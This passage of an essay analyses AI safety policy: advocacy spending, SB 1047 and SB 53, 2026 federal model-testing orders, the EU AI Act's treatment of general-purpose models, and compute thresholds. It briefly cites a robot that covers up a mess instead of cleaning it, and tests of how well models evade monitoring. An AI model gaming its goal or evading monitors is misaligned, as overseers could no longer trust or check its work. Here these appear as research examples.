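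Bankman-Fried's political spending is a better example of haste. In early 2022, a campaign group he funded spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a candidate for Congress in Oregon who had worked on AI governance at Oxford and CSET. Flynn campaigned largely on preventing pandemics, but the amount of money coming from a cryptocurrency billionaire became an issue in the race. He lost the Democratic primary in May by roughly two to one, and winning the seat would have produced only one junior member of the House. The campaign cost more than three times as much as the first class of policy fellows.

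State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024, and the Center for AI Safety's political arm was one of its sponsors. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to follow a written safety plan and be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them over serious harm. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

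Leicht, writing two months later, thought the bill had left "a galvanized opposition to AI safety policy". Opponents who have organised once can do it faster the next time. He argued that laws against future dangers are unusually easy to attack, because companies bear the costs immediately while the public sees no benefit for years. Warnings that seem not to come true also discredit the people who gave them. His example was AI-assisted biological weapons, which some officials had come to see as a more urgent danger than the evidence then supported.

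Trevor Levin, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, thought advocates underestimated the chance that a radical demand would make them and their allies look unreasonable, especially to busy officials who judge a proposal partly by who supports it. Advocates often hope such a demand will widen the range of ideas that politicians take seriously. His impression was that effective groups in Washington more often look for small wins that are good in themselves and leave less to ask for later.

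Levin said he didn't know of much systematic evidence on either side. People replying to him cited some studies in which a radical group made moderate demands more popular and others in which it didn't. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, Elmore recalls that when she began organising for a pause in AI development, safety experts in Berkeley told her a pause was all but impossible. Barely three years later, she writes, the idea was quickly gaining acceptance. She runs a group that campaigns for a pause, and AI improved enormously in those years, so it is hard to tell how much the campaigning contributed.

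The evidence from SB 1047 is ambiguous in the same way. According to Leicht, most of the bill's critics kept opposing it even after its supporters made substantial concessions. The first version may have hardened their opposition, or they may have been against any binding rule from the start. Meta and IBM, for example, had commercial reasons to resist regulation before Wiener drafted the bill.

Later events suggest that any hardening was limited. In 2025, California passed SB 53, a transparency law narrower than SB 1047. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, lists SB 53 among the laws the company has supported. The warnings about biology also look more credible now than they did in 2024. In the same statement, OpenAI endorsed a California bill on screening synthetic DNA orders as a protection against AI-enabled biological threats.

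Leicht acknowledged that his case for patience depends on AI becoming more dangerous gradually. In that scenario, smaller disasters will create better opportunities to legislate, and early demands waste goodwill. If AI becomes dangerous suddenly, a better opportunity than 2023 may never come. He wrote that anyone who thought 2023 was the only chance should, if anything, have pushed harder.

None of this is a good argument against hiring advisers early. Leicht would have put more effort into institutions such as the AI safety institutes, which needed the kind of people the field lacked. People who had drafted bills before might also have avoided some of the provisions that, in Berger's view, mobilised thoughtful opponents of SB 1047. But a bigger field could have made bigger mistakes, because a group that pays full-time advocates will want them to advocate something. It was probably safest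 to spend early money on people who advised governments and to campaign for particular laws later.

### Does 2026 show what a larger field can do?

By 2026 the field had several times as many people as in 2022, and Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in a single year. If people and money had been the main limits on the community's influence, governments should now be doing more of what it wants, and in some ways they are.

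On 9 September, Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the policy window was open "for now" and that Congress should pass mandatory safety rules for the most capable models before it adjourned. He endorsed four Californian bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. OpenAI had not endorsed some of the bills before, and he wrote that it changed its mind because of the recent jump in what AI could do. He didn't credit advocates, and a company would have little reason to, but his explanation is believable.

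The federal government has also gained, by an erratic route, something close to the early access described in many 2023 proposals. In May 2026 President Trump was about to sign an order under which companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models for security testing up to 90 days before release. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that he postponed it after calls from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and his former AI adviser, David Sacks. Officials had spent weeks negotiating the text, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary testing would become licensing in practice.

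In June Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework with access of up to 30 days. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as de facto licensing. The government had thus adopted a rough form of the community's main demand in 2023, but without the published standards and legal limits that a well-drafted law would have provided.

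Kahn traces the May order to Anthropic's Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company had restricted its release. The administration had not acted before that model existed, despite thousands of pages of policy research. The research may still have helped officials decide what to do. Nobody seems to have shown which parts of the arrangement came from the community's work, so the community's contribution in 2026 is harder to trace than CSET's to the chip controls.

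The November 2026 midterms were the first large test of political spending by both sides. Leicht had warned in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that opponents of safety regulation had $200 million in campaign groups ready to attack its advocates, and predicted that both sides would lose by fighting. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), the industry's groups did poorly, the pro-safety groups did well, and strong AI legislation became much more likely. Transformer also found that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses by wide margins, so a group could have done well simply by backing candidates who were going to win anyway.

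Still, a great deal of money went to Flynn's campaign in 2022, when few voters were thinking about his main issue. By 2026, candidates of both parties were campaigning on AI. Kahn reports a Future of Life Institute poll in which 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release and 87% wanted it to be able to block models that threatened national security. The institute is an advocacy group, so its poll may overstate support for its cause, but more than 60 prominent Trump supporters had signed a letter that week asking for much the same thing.

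AI became far more capable between 2023 and 2026, and voters came to worry about jobs, children and data centres, mostly without the community's help. The difference between those years therefore shouldn't be read as the effect of a larger field. Stronger models also made the field larger, since Oehlsen gave the nearness of transformative AI as a reason for spending faster, and governments created many of the new jobs. So part of the growth in staff and money resulted from the same changes that made politicians listen.

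Comparing offices within 2023 would avoid some of this, because the models and the national mood were the same for everyone. A researcher could check, for example, whether congressional offices with a Horizon fellow wrote more or better AI bills than similar offices without one. But offices that asked for an AI fellow were probably more interested in AI already. It would be fairer to compare offices that got a fellow with offices that wanted one and didn't get one, and Horizon should know which those were.

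## Would earlier spending have locked in ideas formed before large language models?

Advisers trained in 2019 would have learned about AI as it was then, when few people had used a large language model. Heavy spending then might have led to laws, organisations and public claims that were poorly suited to the technology of 2023. The EU's AI Act suggests that this risk was real but manageable. EU lawmakers started with a draft that was poorly suited to general-purpose models and spent two years revising it, but they still had a binding law before the United States or Britain had anything comparable.

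### How an early idea gets stuck

Lock-in happens when an early choice persists after the reasons for it no longer apply, because changing it is too difficult. Statutes are an example, since amending one takes a sponsor, votes and time, and companies that have already paid to comply may prefer to keep it unchanged.

Organisations can also become locked into an approach. Once a group has hired specialists in it, its staff, donors and public record all give it reasons to continue. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote in December 2020 that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, but it didn't give up technical research for advocacy until 2024.

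Early claims can also damage reputations. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a distant predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, because it feared people would misuse it. It released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Sceptics have since cited the episode in response to warnings about newer models.

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that governments that act early may entrench policies that don't work, while those that wait leave people exposed to serious risks.

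### What people emphasised between 2015 and 2021

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) strongly influenced the community's agenda in these years. Bostrom took seriously the possibility that one project's AI would improve so suddenly that nobody else could catch up. Anyone who expected this had little reason to draft rules for a market where several companies sell similar models and update them every few months.

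Technical researchers often imagined an agent that learns by earning rewards. The main example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody had penalised that, or cover up a mess instead of cleaning it. Early large language models learned mainly by predicting text, so this picture looked dated for a few years.

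*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues, suggested that researchers assess the risks of some work before releasing it, and OpenAI's cautious release of GPT-2 was an early attempt to do this. The Future of Life Institute published an open letter in 2015 calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. That campaign built contacts among diplomats and arms control specialists, who were not the officials in charge of AI regulation in 2023.

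Governments mostly approached AI regulation by field of use, with different rules for hiring, medicine and policing. The European Commission built its 2021 draft law on this idea, and Britain's March 2023 white paper still relied on it.

It is hard to say which of these ideas were mistakes. Companies now use a lot of reinforcement learning, which means training a model by rewarding good results, so the cleaning robot example is relevant again. So is the idea of sudden improvement. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends that the state be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. A funder that dropped both subjects as outdated in 2023 would have had to return to them three years later.

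### The EU's draft of 2021

The Commission published its draft AI Act on 21 April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI systems by their "intended purpose", the use a provider described in its instructions and sales material. It banned a few uses and imposed heavy duties on high-risk uses in listed areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. Most other uses carried few duties or none. Gibson Dunn's *EU Agrees on a Path Forward for the AI Act* (2023) shows that negotiators kept this basic structure, with four levels of risk, in the December 2023 deal.

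The scheme works well for software that ranks job applicants, because the maker knows what the software is for. A large language model can rank applicants, write poems and explain chemistry, and its developer often doesn't know how customers will use it. If the duties apply only once a customer puts the model to a high-risk use, they fall on a company that didn't train the model and may be unable to test it properly. If every possible use counts as intended, every general-purpose model is high-risk.

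Member states noticed the problem within months. Slovenia, which held the six-month rotating chair of the Council of the EU in late 2021, proposed leaving out general-purpose systems unless somebody used them in a high-risk application. According to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), such systems would not count as having an intended purpose under the proposed text. This was logical, but it would have exempted the developers of the most powerful models from the main duties.

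Later chairs reversed course. Agence Europe reported that on 17 May 2022 member states discussed a French text whose new definition of general-purpose AI included open-source software. The Council adopted its common position in December, a few days after ChatGPT's release. The position left the Commission to decide developers' exact duties later, and Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act* notes that these provisions hadn't changed since a Czech draft in late September. EU governments had therefore agreed in principle to regulate general-purpose AI before ChatGPT made it famous.

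| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's draft | No separate rules |
| November 2021 | Slovenian proposal | New Article 52a, exempt unless part of a high-risk application |
| May 2022 | French proposal | New definition, and some high-risk duties for systems that people might put to high-risk uses |
| December 2022 | Council's position | Articles 4a to 4c, with the Commission to settle the duties later |
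| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Article 28b, with duties for developers of foundation models |
| December 2023 | Provisional deal | Duties for general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most powerful, which became Articles 51 to 56 |

Part of the community had argued for this change from the start. The Future of Life Institute's August 2021 response to the draft urged the EU to cover general-purpose systems. Early spending in Brussels helped to correct an outdated idea, and companies were lobbying over the same provisions.

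### What the repair cost

Just over two years passed between the Slovenian text and the final deal. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that France, Germany and Italy still didn't support the Spanish chair's approach to foundation models days before what might be the last round of talks, on 6 December 2023. If they had held out, they could have delayed the rest of the Act, including its bans and its rules on hiring and policing.

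The new rules also needed a new regulator. National authorities could check products sold in their own countries, but the Council of the EU's Spanish presidency concluded in a note to member states that rules for general-purpose models would need more centralised oversight through an AI Office. The EU ended up with two systems of supervision, one for models and another for the products built on them.

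The boundary between models and products is still unsettled. In April 2026, negotiators revising the AI Act were dividing responsibility between the AI Office and national authorities for cases where one company makes both (Council of the EU, 2026). OpenAI is such a company, and ChatGPT was the example most people had in mind in 2023.

The duty to report serious incidents involving models is unclear too. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* found that OpenAI hadn't reported a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, which distributes software packages, and suggested this might be partly because the scope of the duty is uncertain. Most new laws contain some uncertainty, so not all of this can fairly be blamed on the Act's origins.

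The Act's bans, an idea from the 2021 draft, began to apply in February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models followed that August. CADE's *EU member states back compromise text revising parts of AI Act implementation* explains that the 2026 revision delayed other parts of the Act because technical standards and supervisors were not ready. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists December 2027 and August 2028 as the new dates for high-risk systems. The rules for these systems, the core of the 2021 draft, will therefore apply at least two years after the duties for general-purpose models, which the draft left out.

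The early draft probably helped the EU on balance. The Commission's proposal took 32 months to become a deal. At that speed, a proposal published in January 2023 would have become a deal in September 2025, with a European election in between. A shorter law covering only the largest models might have gone faster, but its supporters would have needed to persuade the same governments without being able to offer concessions on the rest of the Act.

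China's internet regulator similarly had earlier work to build on when it published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and final ones in July. It had already written rules for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, and could reuse parts of them.

The Act is a harder test of lock-in than most of what the community might have funded, because it was a long, binding law whose central concept didn't fit large language models well. Lawmakers kept that concept and added a second one, which made the law more complicated but didn't prevent it from covering them.

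### Ideas that survived ChatGPT

Some of the most useful policy ideas of 2023 were several years old. Tim Hwang argued in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that computing hardware affects who can build AI and how governments might control it. The same year, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, which found that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every three to four months since 2012. The largest run on their chart was for AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play Go.

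The idea of governing AI through chips dates from a time when the most impressive systems played board games. It still applied to language models because it didn't depend on how the AI worked. Training a very capable system took many specialised chips, which only a few companies made and which inspectors could count. CSET didn't have to predict chatbots to do its work on the chip industry, which fed into the export controls of 2022.

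Testing models for dangerous abilities also began before ChatGPT. In *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), Ben Buchanan, Andrew Lohn and colleagues at CSET tested how well GPT-3 could write disinformation. In one experiment, people read five short messages opposing sanctions on China, written by GPT-3 and selected by humans, and the share who opposed sanctions doubled. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure AI systems. Britain created something close to that two years later.

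Individual tests go out of date quickly. Nobody would now learn much by testing whether a model can write a persuasive tweet, for example. But researchers who had tested GPT-3 could write a harder test for GPT-4, and an organisation that employed them didn't have to start again.

Picking out these two ideas relies partly on hindsight. A funder in 2019 couldn't have known that chips would matter more in 2023 than a treaty on autonomous weapons. But it could have asked whether a proposal would still make sense if the leading kind of AI changed, and both ideas would have passed that test.

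### A threshold that aged in three years

Waiting for large language models didn't prevent lock-in. The White House chose its reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release, and California used the same number in SB 53, its 2025 transparency law. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the law's total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

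On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published some of the company's training data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, used less than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. A threshold at that level, applied to each model separately, would not have covered these models.

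The threshold may still catch some models. In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the finding really bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring computation, and noted that Anthropic's figures included reinforcement learning. But Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. He guessed that the first Fable 5 model had needed about three times the threshold, and that newer methods might now match that model with about 10^26.

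Algorithmic progress is the main reason a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. Researchers find better data, model designs and training methods, so each training operation adds more capability. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* estimates how much of the improvement in frontier models comes from these software gains by comparing models' capabilities with the computation used to train them.

If the computation needed for a capability starts at C operations and falls by a factor of g each year, it will be C/g^t after t years. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates of g ranging from 3 to 60. The table shows how many operations a capability that took 10^26 in 2023 would take three years later. The last column assumes 1,000 of the best chips of 2023 running at full theoretical speed, which real training runs don't reach.

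| Yearly fall in computation needed | Operations needed in 2026 | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 3 years |
| 1.7 times | 2 × 10^25 | 8 months |
| 3 times | 4 × 10^24 | 6 weeks |
| 10 times | 10^23 | 28 hours |
| 60 times | 5 × 10^20 | 8 minutes |

The bottom row is hard to believe as an average over three years, but even at the lowest estimate in *The Closing Window*, a developer could match the capability with about a twenty-seventh of the computation. The 1.7 in the table comes from Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which warned that SB 53's threshold would drift because efficiency doubles every 16 months. That rate now looks much too slow, so the threshold would become outdated even faster than the piece warned.

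Developers have other ways to build capable models with less training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three: letting a model reason for longer when it answers, training it on a stronger model's outputs, and fine-tuning an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the original computation. It also quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who thought fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

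Meanwhile, as Orrick pointed out, cheaper chips and larger budgets push more developers over any fixed compute threshold. In October 2026 David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, complained that a bill drafted by Anthropic set its threshold at 10^25 and would eventually cover much smaller start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks and Hooker could both be right, because a fixed threshold can miss an efficient, dangerous model and still burden a company whose larger model is harmless.

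A regulator therefore has to decide what the threshold is for. To keep up with one dangerous capability, it has to lower the threshold every year, but to cover only the few richest developers, it may have to raise it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes the threshold as an initial filter, which seems the most sensible use. Officials can use it to choose which models to examine, then test those models to learn more about the danger.

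A new measure could repeat the mistake. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan objected that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. On Anthropic's index, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, even though GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result. Kaplan preferred to combine several kinds of evidence, including tests of what finished models can do and how well they evade monitoring.

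If training keeps getting cheaper, governing AI through hardware may stop working. *The Closing Window* gives the example of a dangerous model trainable on a single consumer chip. Nobody could find the developers of such a model by looking for large data centres, whatever compute threshold the law set.

### Can a law be built to change?

How hard it is to change an old threshold depends on who has the power to change it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and it lets the Commission change that number without sending the whole Act back through the legislature.

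According to a California Assembly analysis, one version of the state's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have let a new state agency set, from 2027, how many operations a model's training had to use for the bill to cover it. But the bill also covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the agency couldn't change that figure. As training got cheaper, dangerous models could have fallen below the cost threshold even if the agency had kept lowering the operations threshold.

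Governor Newsom said in his veto message that AI regulation had to keep pace with the technology. Yet SB 53, which he signed the next year, contains a number that only the legislature can change. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Its first report is due within weeks of Kaplan's figures.

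Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that this might work in California, whose legislature passes hundreds of substantial bills a year, but not in Congress. Events in California have since given that argument some support. On 18 November 2026, less than 14 months after SB 53 became law, Newsom's government recommended mandatory safety standards, independent testing and the power to shut down a dangerous model. The legislature still has to act, but nobody seems to have treated SB 53 as a reason not to regulate further.

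A mistake such as a badly chosen threshold is harder to undo once several states have copied it, because each has to correct its own law. GovAI notes that New York and Illinois have already developed frameworks similar to California's, and expects California's early choices, such as which companies to cover, to shape the state's policy for years.

### Which spending was riskiest?

The risk depends mainly on how specific the purchase is and how easily somebody can reverse it.

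| Early spending | What would be hard to undo | Lock-in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign for a detailed federal law | Numbers and definitions that only Congress can change | Highest |
| Organisation built around one policy or theory | Staff, donors and a public record committed to it | High |
| Publicity for one scenario or date | Credibility, if the prediction fails | High |
| Think tank with a broad subject | Some staff expertise | Moderate |
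| Draft powers of inspection, penalties and appeals | Very little until a legislature passes them | Low |
| Fellowships and training in how to test models | Very little, since each class ends and tests can change | Lowest |

If one funder selects fellows who share its outlook and one network trains them, they may take the same outdated assumptions into a dozen offices. But Horizon placements are temporary and the next class can learn from newer models, whereas an amendment to a federal law has no regular opportunity for such updates.

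The spending at the top of the table was also the least likely to succeed before 2023, because Congress was passing almost no AI laws. Fear of lock-in was a good reason not to fund a detailed licensing campaign in 2019, but a poor reason to have only three AI fellows in government when ChatGPT came out.
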